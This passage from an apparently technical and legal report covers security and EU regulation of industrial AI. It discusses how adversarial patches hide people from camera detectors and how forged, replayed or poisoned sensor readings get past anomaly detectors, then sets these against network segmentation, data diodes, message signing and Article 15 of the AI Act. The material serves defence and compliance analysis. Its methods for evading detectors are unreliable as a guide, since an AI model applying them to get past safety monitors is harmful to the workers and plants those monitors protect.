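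IEC 61496 covers protective devices, including light curtains and laser scanners, and sorts them into types by how well they keep working after faults. Its tests include interference from other light sources, such as lamps and sunlight, and from electrical disturbance. Passing these tests shows that a device tolerates normal factory conditions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary standards for electromagnetic compatibility do not stop deliberate interference, and that earlier attacks succeeded against compliant equipment.

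Machine safety has long dealt with workers who deliberately bypass guards. ISO 14119, on interlocked guards, asks designers to reduce both the opportunity and the motive to do so. The same approach suits a worker who wears a patch to hide from the camera and avoid stoppages. If the camera causes fewer unnecessary stops, fewer people have a motive to hide from it.

Amos advises treating the camera as one sensor among several and sending mismatches to a person for review. A plant that pairs a scanner with a camera can save the image whenever the scanner detects something in its field and the camera does not. Most of these images will show pallets, trolleys or ordinary misses, but a person in a strange shirt would also be among them. Over some months, the saved images also let the plant estimate how often the detector misses people under the plant's own lighting and camera angle.

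## Securing the path from sensor to model in a plant

A printed patch fools a camera without anyone touching a computer, but most of the other attacks in the experiments need access to the plant's network or controllers, which ordinary security measures can deny. On 3 December 2025, CISA issued advice for plants that use AI, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

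### What the agencies ask of operators

The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to learn how AI can fail in a plant, check whether an established tool would do the same job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

To protect data integrity, they want operators to control where training data are kept and who can change them. They mention adversarial inputs only in passing, among the attacks that operators should add to their threat models. Their worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example requires operators to protect the aggregated data in transit and in storage and to log every access or change. It sets no requirements for the readings before aggregation, so data from a vibration sensor that someone has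 turned on its mount would meet every requirement.

The advice on human oversight is more useful against manipulated inputs. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Staff should learn to check a model's output against other sources, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This only works if the other source is independent, since the operators at Natanz were in the loop but were looking at false values.

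The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the change. Allied agencies repeated part of this advice in October 2026, telling critical infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks in case AI becomes unavailable, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. More plants than that could probably run without AI, since an operator who switches off a model usually still has the PLCs. But if the false data comes from a sensor, falling back to the PLC does not help, because it acts on the same false reading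 as the model did.

The agencies state that every action under the guidance is voluntary. In October 2026 the NSA published further advice on zero trust, which means assuming an intruder is already inside the network and verifying every user and device. The advice is mainly for national security and defence systems, and the announcement gave no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, has asked CISA for mandatory rules, but only for equipment that federal agencies own, according to Greig (2026) in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, places binding duties on manufacturers of connected products.

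### Zones, conduits and one-way links

The measures behind this guidance usually follow IEC 62443, a series of standards developed by the International Society of Automation (ISA). Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and let data pass between zones only through controlled paths called conduits. In a waterworks, the PLC and sensors of one treatment stage might form one zone, SCADA and the historian another, and the anomaly detector a third. A firewall on each conduit allows only the expected traffic, so an infected office laptop cannot send false readings to the detector. The standards also define four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against well-funded attackers with specialist skills.

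Zones can be very small. Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies (UK NCSC, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that is allowed to communicate only with its own controller. An intruder elsewhere in the plant then has to break into that controller or sensor first.

In the WADI experiments, a black-box attacker confined to one PLC's signals did noticeably worse than one who could read and forge every signal, while a white-box attacker needed only one PLC to suppress most of the alarms. Segmentation therefore protects the detector much better if the intruder cannot get a copy of the model, which is a good reason to keep the model's files and training recordings in a separate zone from the PLCs. Firewalls and virtual networks can also be misconfigured, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that segmentation alone is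 not foolproof.

A stricter form of conduit is the data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in one direction only. The UK NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian through a one-way link to a second historian in a buffer network, where office systems can query it. An AI model can use that copy too. An attacker who takes over the model's computer or the vendor's cloud service then has no path back to the pumps.

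A data diode does not check the data it carries, so false readings can pass through it. Because it carries data only one way, it also rules out some uses. An inspection model has to send its decision back to the reject arm, and a monitor that adds a watermark to the plant's commands has to be on the control side of the diode. The UK NCSC advises against using a pair of diodes, one in each direction, with ordinary software on the trusted side to process incoming data.

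It also recommends checking data at each boundary against a description of what is allowed. This check would have stopped the impossible pump settings that got past one of the BATADAL detectors, but it would not catch a false tank level within the normal range.

### Signing and time-stamping a reading

Authentication lets the receiver check who sent a reading and whether anyone has changed it on the way. In a common method, the sender and receiver share a secret key K, and the sender attaches a short tag to each message:

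tag = MAC(K, sensor number, counter, time, value)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, called a tag, nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Suppose sensor 7 sends message 5,001 at 10:15:03 with a level of 2.41 metres and a tag computed from these values. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two. If an intruder has changed 2.41 to 1.90, the tags differ, and the chance of guessing a valid 128-bit tag is 1 in 2¹²⁸. If the intruder replays yesterday's message, the tag is valid, but the receiver has already received that counter value. If the intruder delays a message by ten minutes, the timestamp reveals the delay, provided that the clocks agree.

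The intruder can still block messages, so the receiver must treat missing messages as a fault. A display that keeps showing the last valid level is as dangerous as a frozen sensor. With a shared key, anyone who takes over the receiver can also forge readings. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key that only the sender holds, but they need more computation.

The zero-trust guide from CISA and other US agencies prioritizes signing, which proves where a message came from, over encryption, which keeps it secret. If a certificate expires, the receiver can still read a signed but unencrypted message, so the process can continue. The agencies add that frequent updates of process values are often not worth encrypting. This advice is sound if the plant signs everything. If it signs only part of the path, a forger can train on the unencrypted readings, as at WADI.

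Several old industrial protocols now have authenticated versions, including Modbus Security, DNP3 Secure Authentication and CIP Security. A plant that cannot change its devices can put a gateway in front of them and send the old protocol through an encrypted, authenticated tunnel, but the link between the gateway and the device stays unprotected. Many sensors also send their reading as an analogue current of 4 to 20 milliamps, which cannot carry an authentication tag, so the PLC's input is the earliest point where the reading can be signed.

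### Protecting the controller itself

A signature is only as trustworthy as the device that makes it. If malicious code runs on the PLC, as it did at Natanz, the PLC signs false readings with its genuine key.

Intruders now often reach controllers. In April 2026 CISA warned that Iran-linked attackers were manipulating internet-connected PLCs and changing the data on operators' displays (Automation World, *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*). In July federal agencies updated the warning with advice on detecting malicious changes to reusable blocks of PLC code and named more manufacturers whose controllers were targets (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*).

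An advisory of 19 August describes attackers who used AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens S7 controllers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, their tools imitated legitimate monitoring software and could read and write the controller's memory. The agencies behind the advisory think the attackers were studying the plants to prepare for later disruption. The same read access would let them record normal operation, which is all they would need for a replay or a black-box forgery.

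Some protections are simple. CISA advised owners of Rockwell controllers to turn the physical switch on each device to its run position, which is meant to block remote changes to the program. Engineers can also use a separate computer to regularly compare the code on each PLC with a trusted copy. For new equipment, one part of IEC 62443 sets requirements for components at each security level. ISA (2026) is developing a stricter certification with the NSA that will also cover six requirements the NSA has published for smart controllers. The scheme is for national security systems, so a waterworks would have to ask for certified products voluntarily.

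### Why many plants go without these measures

According to the zero-trust guide, most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, and operators often disable the secure options of newer protocols to simplify integration or keep older equipment working. CISA said in a report of 10 February 2026, quoted by the news site MeriTalk, that secure versions have existed for more than two decades.

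For that report, CISA interviewed operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises their reasons for the slow adoption. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did, sometimes with licence fees on top. Some protection messages in electricity substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that signing would take too long on weak processors. They also worried that an expired certificate could cause a device to drop a critical safety message. It is often unclear whether the engineers who run the devices or the security staff who manage the keys are responsible for certificates.

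Signing readings can also use up most of the bandwidth on old communication lines. Suppose each reading needs 24 extra bytes for its tag, counter and timestamp. On a serial line that carries 9,600 bits a second, at 11 bits per byte, those bytes take 27.5 milliseconds to send. With 30 devices on the line, signing adds 0.8 seconds to every round of readings, which is nearly all the time available if the SCADA system polls each device every second. The same 24 bytes are negligible for a camera frame like those in the car-camera experiment, which holds about 2.4 million bytes, but the camera still needs a processor fast enough to compute the tag.

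Equipment that runs continuously for decades offers few chances to install updates. The UK NCSC advises operators to treat devices without security updates as untrusted and to rely on segmentation around them only until they can replace the devices.

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) found that Modbus, which has no authentication, was the most common industrial service on the internet. About a fifth of the Modbus devices also returned information that helps an attacker identify them. Internet scans cover only plants with exposed equipment, which are probably the worst cases.

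A newer protocol does not solve the problem by itself. OPC UA has security built in, but Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, found security problems in 92% of the installations they could reach. Of the hosts, 24% had no access control, 24% had security functions switched off, and 25% used outdated cryptography. Several hundred devices shared one certificate, so an attacker with the key from one could impersonate the others.

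### Can a secure network replace a robust model?

The table shows how far segmentation and signing would have stopped the attacks in the earlier experiments and incidents, assuming the plant had installed both correctly.

| Attack | Where the data become false | Would segmentation and signing stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged readings sent to SCADA | On the network | Yes, if the PLC signs its readings |
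| False frames in a camera's video stream | On the network | Yes, if the camera signs each frame |
| Malicious code on a PLC | In the controller | Only if segmentation keeps the intruder out |
| Altered inspection images from a supplier | On the supplier's computer | No, the supplier is allowed to send images |
| Radio interference with a camera cable | Before the camera's processor | No, the camera signs the disturbed image |
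| Printed patch or scratched lens | In front of the image sensor | No |
| Vibration sensor moved or turned | At the machine | No |

Plants have good reason to spend on the network first. One key protects the operators' displays, the PLCs and every model that uses the readings. A tag exposes a change of one brightness level as surely as a change of a hundred, so the protection does not depend on a perturbation budget. It also leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, whereas adversarial training raised the share of wrong fault diagnoses on unaltered data from 10% to 23%. In the production-line example, PatchGuard missed 49 of 100 defects in unaltered images, against 4 for PatchCore, and was worth using only if an attacker altered the images of about two thirds of the defective parts. On a line whose own cameras sign their images, such an attacker would first have to take over the cameras or the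 computer that checks the tags.

Real intruders have also used easier methods. According to Greig, the 2026 attacks on hundreds of US water systems involved devices that should not have been online, many with default passwords or none. Changing those passwords would have helped more than retraining a detector. An attacker can reach hundreds of sites over the internet, while a person with a printed pattern has to visit each one and may be caught there.

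Signing sensor data does not stop an attacker who is already at the sensor or has permission to send data. A signature proves that a message came from a particular device and that nobody changed it afterwards, but a camera pointed at an adversarial patch will sign an accurate image of the patch. Similarly, a supplier can sign altered images with its own valid key. Many people in a factory can also touch the equipment, and some have a motive to tamper with it, such as a worker who wants to avoid stoppages.

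Adversarial training does little against a tank sensor stuck at a plausible level, and the plant needs an independent instrument to detect the fault. Money for model hardening is therefore better spent on systems that take images from outsiders or film places where people can put things in front of the camera. For a model that reads signed data from sensors in a locked building, the accuracy lost to hardening is hard to justify.

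Most plants don't yet have signed data, and many will run old equipment for years. Better detection models are attractive in the meantime because a detector can be replaced without stopping the process. The most useful models compare many sensors over time, because they benefit from even partial network protection. If authentication covers enough signals, an intruder who forges the rest has to keep them consistent with true readings they can't change. At WADI, replaying only 15 of the 82 signals made the attack easier to detect.

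Signed readings would also make retraining safer. If the historian stores each tag with its value, engineers who later discover a compromised sensor can find and remove all of its records before they train the next detector. They could not do this with the SWaT recordings, where they would have to rely on someone's memory of the day to identify mislabelled or poisoned data.

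## Which industrial AI systems EU law covers

Advice from CISA and its partner agencies to plants that use AI is voluntary. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires protection against manipulated input data as part of cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. A factory that builds a model for its own use is also a provider.

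### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. These laws cover machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other things. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation called a notified body checks the product or the manufacturer's quality system.

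Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended use. Most of the listed uses, such as recruitment and border control, affect people's rights. Point 2 matters most to utilities because it covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex III does not list factories, so a factory's AI system is usually high-risk only through the product route.

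On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act had required guidelines by 2 February. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and they were still a draft on 12 November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

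### What counts as a safety component

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". Article 3(14) defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition from 27 July 2026. Both criteria remain, but a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety.

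A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The reason given in Recital 7, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, is that the old definition was unclear and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their risks justified.

Article 6(1b) limits this exclusion. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if its purpose is efficiency. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. This AI is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire, even though saving energy is not a safety function. AI that only learns the household's heating schedule is not a safety component, because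 the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill.

A successful attack should count as a failure in this sense, although the draft's definition doesn't mention attacks. The definition lists false negatives, false positives and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions, and it includes causes outside the product, such as an unforeseen data format. A person detector that misses someone wearing an adversarial patch produces a false negative, even though an attacker caused it.

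The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exempt a provider whose advertising promotes a high-risk use. Buyers can also become providers. If a plant buys a pallet-counting camera system and connects it to the safety laser scanner so that the scanner ignores pallets, the plant has changed the system's purpose. If the new use is high-risk, the provider's duties pass to the plant under Article 25.

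### Machinery has moved to its own regulation

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves the requirements to the law for that sector. In July, the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 15 no longer applies directly to the maker of an AI safety component for a robot. Article 6(1) still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk.

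The Commission must fill the gap with delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under a power in an existing law. These acts will add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament or the Council can block each act within two months, and either can extend that period by two more, so the Commission has to finish well before the deadline.

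In the meantime, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards. The law presumes that an AI system following these European standards complies with the Act. Until the Machinery Regulation has AI standards of its own, such a system will also be presumed to meet that Regulation's future AI requirements. This helps little for now, because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and only one of the AI Act's harmonised standards had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). That standard covers quality management, not resistance to attacks.

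### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The Machinery Regulation's own rules on tampering will apply to all new machinery from 20 January 2027, whether or not its AI is high-risk. Annex III requires protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate alteration. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately. They must also protect hardware that transmits signals or data relevant to that software, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in the software and this hardware.

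Under a separate requirement, control systems must withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazard. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that creates a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Records of safety-software versions must stay available for five years after each upload.

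For a camera on a robot cell, the corruption rule clearly covers false frames sent over the network and a replaced model file. It is a poor fit for a printed patch that fools the camera, because the patch doesn't alter the machine's software, stored data or cables. The rule on control systems is broad enough to cover a patch worn by an outsider. It is less clear whether a worker who hides from the camera to avoid stoppages is a "third party", but manufacturers must also design for foreseeable misuse.

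### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The second condition of the product route, third-party assessment, depends on a list in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Part A of the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. Makers of these products must always involve a notified body. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission counts products from both parts as meeting the condition, so the maker's choice of procedure does not change the classification.

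The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most industrial models learn before delivery and then stay fixed until the next update. On a narrow reading, these models do not evolve, and Part A covers only systems that continue to learn in service. The ordinary meaning of the word supports this reading, as does a comparison with the AI Act, whose definition of AI systems makes adaptiveness optional (they "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment"). If lawmakers had wanted to include every AI safety component, they could have referred simply to AI.

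A broad reading covers a frozen network because its behaviour evolved through training instead of coming from an engineer's rules. The words "partially" and "using machine learning approaches" also suggest that lawmakers wanted to include it. Under the narrow reading, which excludes it, a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by freezing the network and sending out new weights every month. That reading saves manufacturers the cost of a notified body but leaves workers without an outside check.

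A detector sold separately is on the list under either reading, because it is a protective device that detects persons. The dispute matters when a robot maker builds its own frozen detector into the robot. On the narrow reading, an ordinary industrial robot isn't on the list, so the maker can assess it without a third party. The built-in detector then doesn't meet the second condition and isn't high-risk, although it does the same job as one sold separately.

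Freezing a network's weights gives it little protection against manipulated input data. The patches that hid people from YOLO detectors worked on models whose weights no longer changed. A network that continues to learn can also be poisoned while in use, as in the gradual attacks on SWaT detectors, which is a good reason for extra checks.

### Dates, and the exemption for older designs

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for products.

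| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its rules on corruption and control systems |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for listed uses, such as water supply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for products in Section A, such as pressure equipment (originally 2 August 2027), and the latest date for the delegated acts on machinery |
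| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The dates are now fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Omnibus does not tie them to the publication of standards, and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, the exemption applies to a type and model, not to each unit. If a company sells one unit of a pressure-monitoring system in July 2028, it can still sell identical units in 2038 without meeting Article 15.

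It isn't clear when retraining ends the exemption. The AI Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, but older systems never had such an assessment. Weekly retraining on recent plant data is probably not a significant change if the provider described it from the start, while a new network with different sensors probably is. Hardening an old detector against attacks could therefore end its exemption, which gives plants a reason not to do it.

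The exemption is from duties under the AI Act. Robot makers' duties will come from the Machinery Regulation, so the delegated acts may have to address older AI designs in machines separately.

### Four systems, step by step

The table applies these rules to the types of system in the experiments. Most types appear twice because several results depend on how the provider describes the system.

| System | Safety component? | Likely status |
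|---|---|---|
| Camera that looks for scratches | No | Not high-risk |
| Camera that checks brake parts for cracks | Disputable | Probably not high-risk |
| Person detector for robot cells, sold separately | Yes | High-risk, under the Machinery Regulation |
| Frozen person detector built into a robot | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| Waterworks monitor that looks only for network intruders | No | Not high-risk |
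| Waterworks monitor that warns of dangerous process states | Probably | High-risk if the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Fault diagnosis that advises chemical engineers | Usually not | Not high-risk |
| Model that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Yes | High-risk, under the AI Act directly |

A defect camera that rejects scratched bottles performs quality control without a safety purpose, and a missed scratch injures nobody. Article 6(1a) therefore excludes it. If an attacker makes it scrap a day's output, the plant loses money, but the European Commission does not treat purely financial loss as a danger to health and safety.

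A camera that checks brake parts is harder to classify. Its purpose is to find cracks that could kill a driver if missed, so the exclusion for non-safety quality control does not fit. But the product route covers safety components of a regulated product, and the Commission's draft requires the system to be, or be intended to be, part of that product. The camera stays in the factory. By contrast, a sensor in the car that warns of worn brakes would be a safety component.

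The camera is also part of an inspection machine, which falls under the Machinery Regulation, but it probably does not meet the second condition, because an ordinary inspection machine needs no third-party assessment. It may not meet the definition either. One could argue that the camera's failure endangers people and that the definition does not say where those people must be. However, the Commission's draft assesses failure by the hazards associated with the product, and cracked brakes are not a hazard of the inspection machine.

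As a result, the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement most likely does not apply when a supplier uploads altered photographs of its own castings, the case in which altering images is most profitable. The car maker remains responsible for safe brakes under vehicle and product liability rules, but the AI Act would not require it to test the inspection model against such images.

The European Commission's examples of safety components include a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop or a speed reduction, if its purpose is to prevent injury. This still applies when there is a laser scanner beside the camera, even if the scanner stops the robot and the vision system only slows it. Whether the system needs a third-party assessment depends on whether the maker sells it separately and on the meaning of "self-evolving".

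If the same camera can mute the scanner, a provider would not avoid the classification by advertising the camera purely as a way to reduce stoppages. Under Article 6(1b), the classification depends on the possible injury.

**Intrusion detectors in a water plant.** For listed uses, the definition of a safety component is narrower in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) requires a system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. It lists six functions that qualify:

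- detecting situations that may directly cause physical harm
- detecting the need for maintenance that prevents such harm
- preventing harm
- limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences
- controlling or supervising another safety system

The draft also requires that a government has designated the operator as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same system is outside the scope if an operator without that status uses it, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Operators don't have to tell a supplier that they have this status, and can instead ask for a compliant system in the contract.

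Recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A program that searches a waterworks' network traffic for malware is therefore not high-risk, even if much depends on it. The draft also treats a tool that monitors a power grid's communication networks as not high-risk.

The detectors that Erba and colleagues attacked are different because they read tank levels, flows and pump states. An intruder, a broken valve or an overflowing tank can each raise the residual. If the provider sells such a detector to warn operators of dangerous states in the plant, it detects abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure, which the draft gives as an example of the first function. The draft also counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. If the provider sells the same detector only to detect intrusions, the provider could claim the cybersecurity exclusion.

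An AI system that detects anomalies in electricity grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures. According to the European Commission's online list, it is not high-risk if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only gives the operator more information for a decision. Most waterworks detectors send an alarm to a person, so they could fit either description.

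Under the draft, it also matters whether a backup could prevent the harm. A plant with a separate float switch wired to the inlet valve has a better case that its detector is not a safety component, which gives operators a sensible incentive to install such a switch. But the draft dates from May, before Article 6(1b) became law. An AI controller that sets the chlorine dose can harm people by failing, whether or not its purpose is protective, and the final guidelines will have to explain how the six functions fit with Article 6(1b).

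The exclusion for cybersecurity tools applies only to critical infrastructure. According to the draft, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component in the product route if its failure endangers people. A program that blocks false commands to a robot could therefore count as a safety component, but one that does the same for a pumping station does not because the exclusion applies.

**Fault diagnosis in a chemical plant.** Chemical production is not a listed use, although treating natural gas is, and so is treating industrial waste water if that is an essential part of the operator's business. Annex I also does not include the Seveso III Directive, the main EU law on major accidents at chemical sites. A network that uses the plant's signals to show engineers which valve is probably stuck is therefore not high-risk unless it is part of a regulated product.

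Pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres are such products. The Commission's examples include AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, and AI that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown. The law on pressure equipment requires a notified body for all but the lowest hazard categories, so the second condition is usually met. Pressure equipment is still in Section A, so Article 15 will bind the provider directly from 2 August 2028.

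A soft sensor falls between these cases. A false estimate of product purity wastes material, but a false estimate of the temperature in an unstable reactor can cause a runaway if the controller acts on it. Article 6(1b) makes the temperature soft sensor a safety component, but it is high-risk only if it is also part of the pressure equipment. A model that the plant's own engineers add to the control system years later may not be part of that equipment, even though a false estimate from it could cause the same runaway.

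### The case for the change and the case against it

EU lawmakers justify the Omnibus mainly by cost. Standards and national authorities were late, so companies faced a heavier burden than expected. For machinery, lawmakers also cite the risk of overlapping rules. A robot with an AI safety component would have fallen under two sets of technical requirements, and its maker could have needed two assessments. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should now need only one assessment for the whole machine.

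The argument about overlap is fairly strong for robots, because the Machinery Regulation already addresses tampering and engineers have to assess the camera, scanner and brakes together anyway. It is weaker as a reason for delay, because although late standards make compliance harder, attackers can target person detectors and process monitors before the standards are ready.

EUROGIP cautions that the change's real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the AI requirements to machines. Lawmakers cited the risk of a legal gap as a reason for the 2028 deadline. If the Commission misses that deadline, a high-risk person detector will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general rules on malicious attempts, but no requirement written for attacks on AI models.

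The exemption for older designs weakens protection for longer than the delay does, because it has no end date for private companies. The delay also gives providers 12 to 16 more months to exempt a design by bringing it to market.

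## What Article 15 of the AI Act requires, and how it is read

Providers of high-risk AI systems must meet Article 15. Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in these respects throughout the lifecycle. Under paragraph 2, the Commission encourages benchmarks. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attacks.

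Article 15 contains no numbers, so the provider of a waterworks monitor has until 2 December 2027 to work out from the wording how much resistance to false readings is enough. The wording also matters to robot makers, because the delegated acts on machinery must reflect it. For products that stay directly under the Act, such as pressure equipment, the European Commission may limit Article 15 where the sector's own law protects people equally well. The deadline for the acts that specify these limits is 2 August 2027.

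### How much protection is "appropriate"

Nolte and colleagues read "appropriate" together with Article 8(1), which refers to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and with Article 9, which requires risk management. Under Article 9, some risk may remain after all measures, as long as it is acceptable. They conclude that a complex model does not have to withstand every attack, since nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to each defence.

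Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares this with the safety-regulation principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider keeps reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk, nobody should deploy the system.

Suppose a provider estimates that a hidden attack on a waterworks would cause 5 million euros of harm and would succeed once in 200 years, an expected loss of 25,000 euros a year. An independent sensor that costs 3,000 euros a year and cuts that loss to 5,000 is clearly worth having. A hardened model that halves the remaining loss but costs 100,000 euros a year would cost 40 times what it saves, so the provider could leave it out.

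The figure of 200 years is the weak point. Engineers can use records of worn valves to estimate how often a valve fails, but no such records exist for attacks on industrial AI, and an attack that works at one site may work at every site with the same model. A provider could therefore reach almost any conclusion by choosing the frequency. The comparison also fits the Act imperfectly, because Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, without mentioning cost. Cost is therefore a good reason to choose the cheaper of two equally protective measures, but a much weaker reason to leave a known and dangerous attack unaddressed.

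Article 15 requires both accuracy and cybersecurity, but hardening a model against manipulated data can make it less accurate. Adversarial training more than doubled the share of wrong fault diagnoses on unaltered data, so a provider could improve cybersecurity and fall short on accuracy. Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance between the requirements but does not explain how to achieve it.

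Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on unaltered and altered data, and Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. The random forest that labelled every SWaT record normal detected no attacks but was still 88% accurate. An attack meant to hide an intrusion could not have lowered that figure, so by this measure the model was perfectly robust. Article 15(3) leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

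### What "consistently" could mean

The Act does not define consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric varies over time. If one detector catches 90% of dangerous states in every quarter of a year, and another catches 98% in each of the first three quarters and 66% in the last, both average 90%. The standard deviation is zero for the first and about 14 percentage points for the second. The second detector's drop suggests that something changed in the last quarter, perhaps the season or a retraining.

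A detector that catches 66% in every quarter is perfectly consistent, so low variance is not enough. Variance is also a poor measure of resistance to attack, because an intruder needs the detector to fail only once, at a chosen moment, and an hour of failure barely changes a quarterly average. It makes more sense to compare each new version's worst test result with the previous version's.

It is also unclear when the duty begins. The Act uses "lifecycle" in Article 15 and "lifetime" elsewhere, and Nolte and colleagues consider whether "lifecycle" includes design and development. For a plant, it matters more that the duty continues after delivery. A detector that passed its tests in 2028 and has since learned from falsified readings no longer performs consistently, even if nobody has changed its code.

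### Accidents in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

In machine learning, "robustness" covers both noisy data and deliberate attacks. Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act splits the two, covering unintentional causes in Article 15(4), on robustness, and intentional ones in Article 15(5), on cybersecurity.

Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower standard for attacks is justified because providers have more control over faults than over attackers.

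The split between paragraphs 4 and 5 can be awkward to apply, as with the vibration sensor on the fan in Xanthi. Paragraph 4 applies if the sensor works loose and paragraph 5 if someone deliberately turns it, but the cause may be unknown until a technician looks. A provider who tests for a turned sensor should therefore aim for the stricter level.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does not make this distinction, since its definition of a cyber threat includes accidental events. This matters because Article 42(2) of the AI Act accepts a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence of compliance with Article 15, to the extent that it covers the same requirements.

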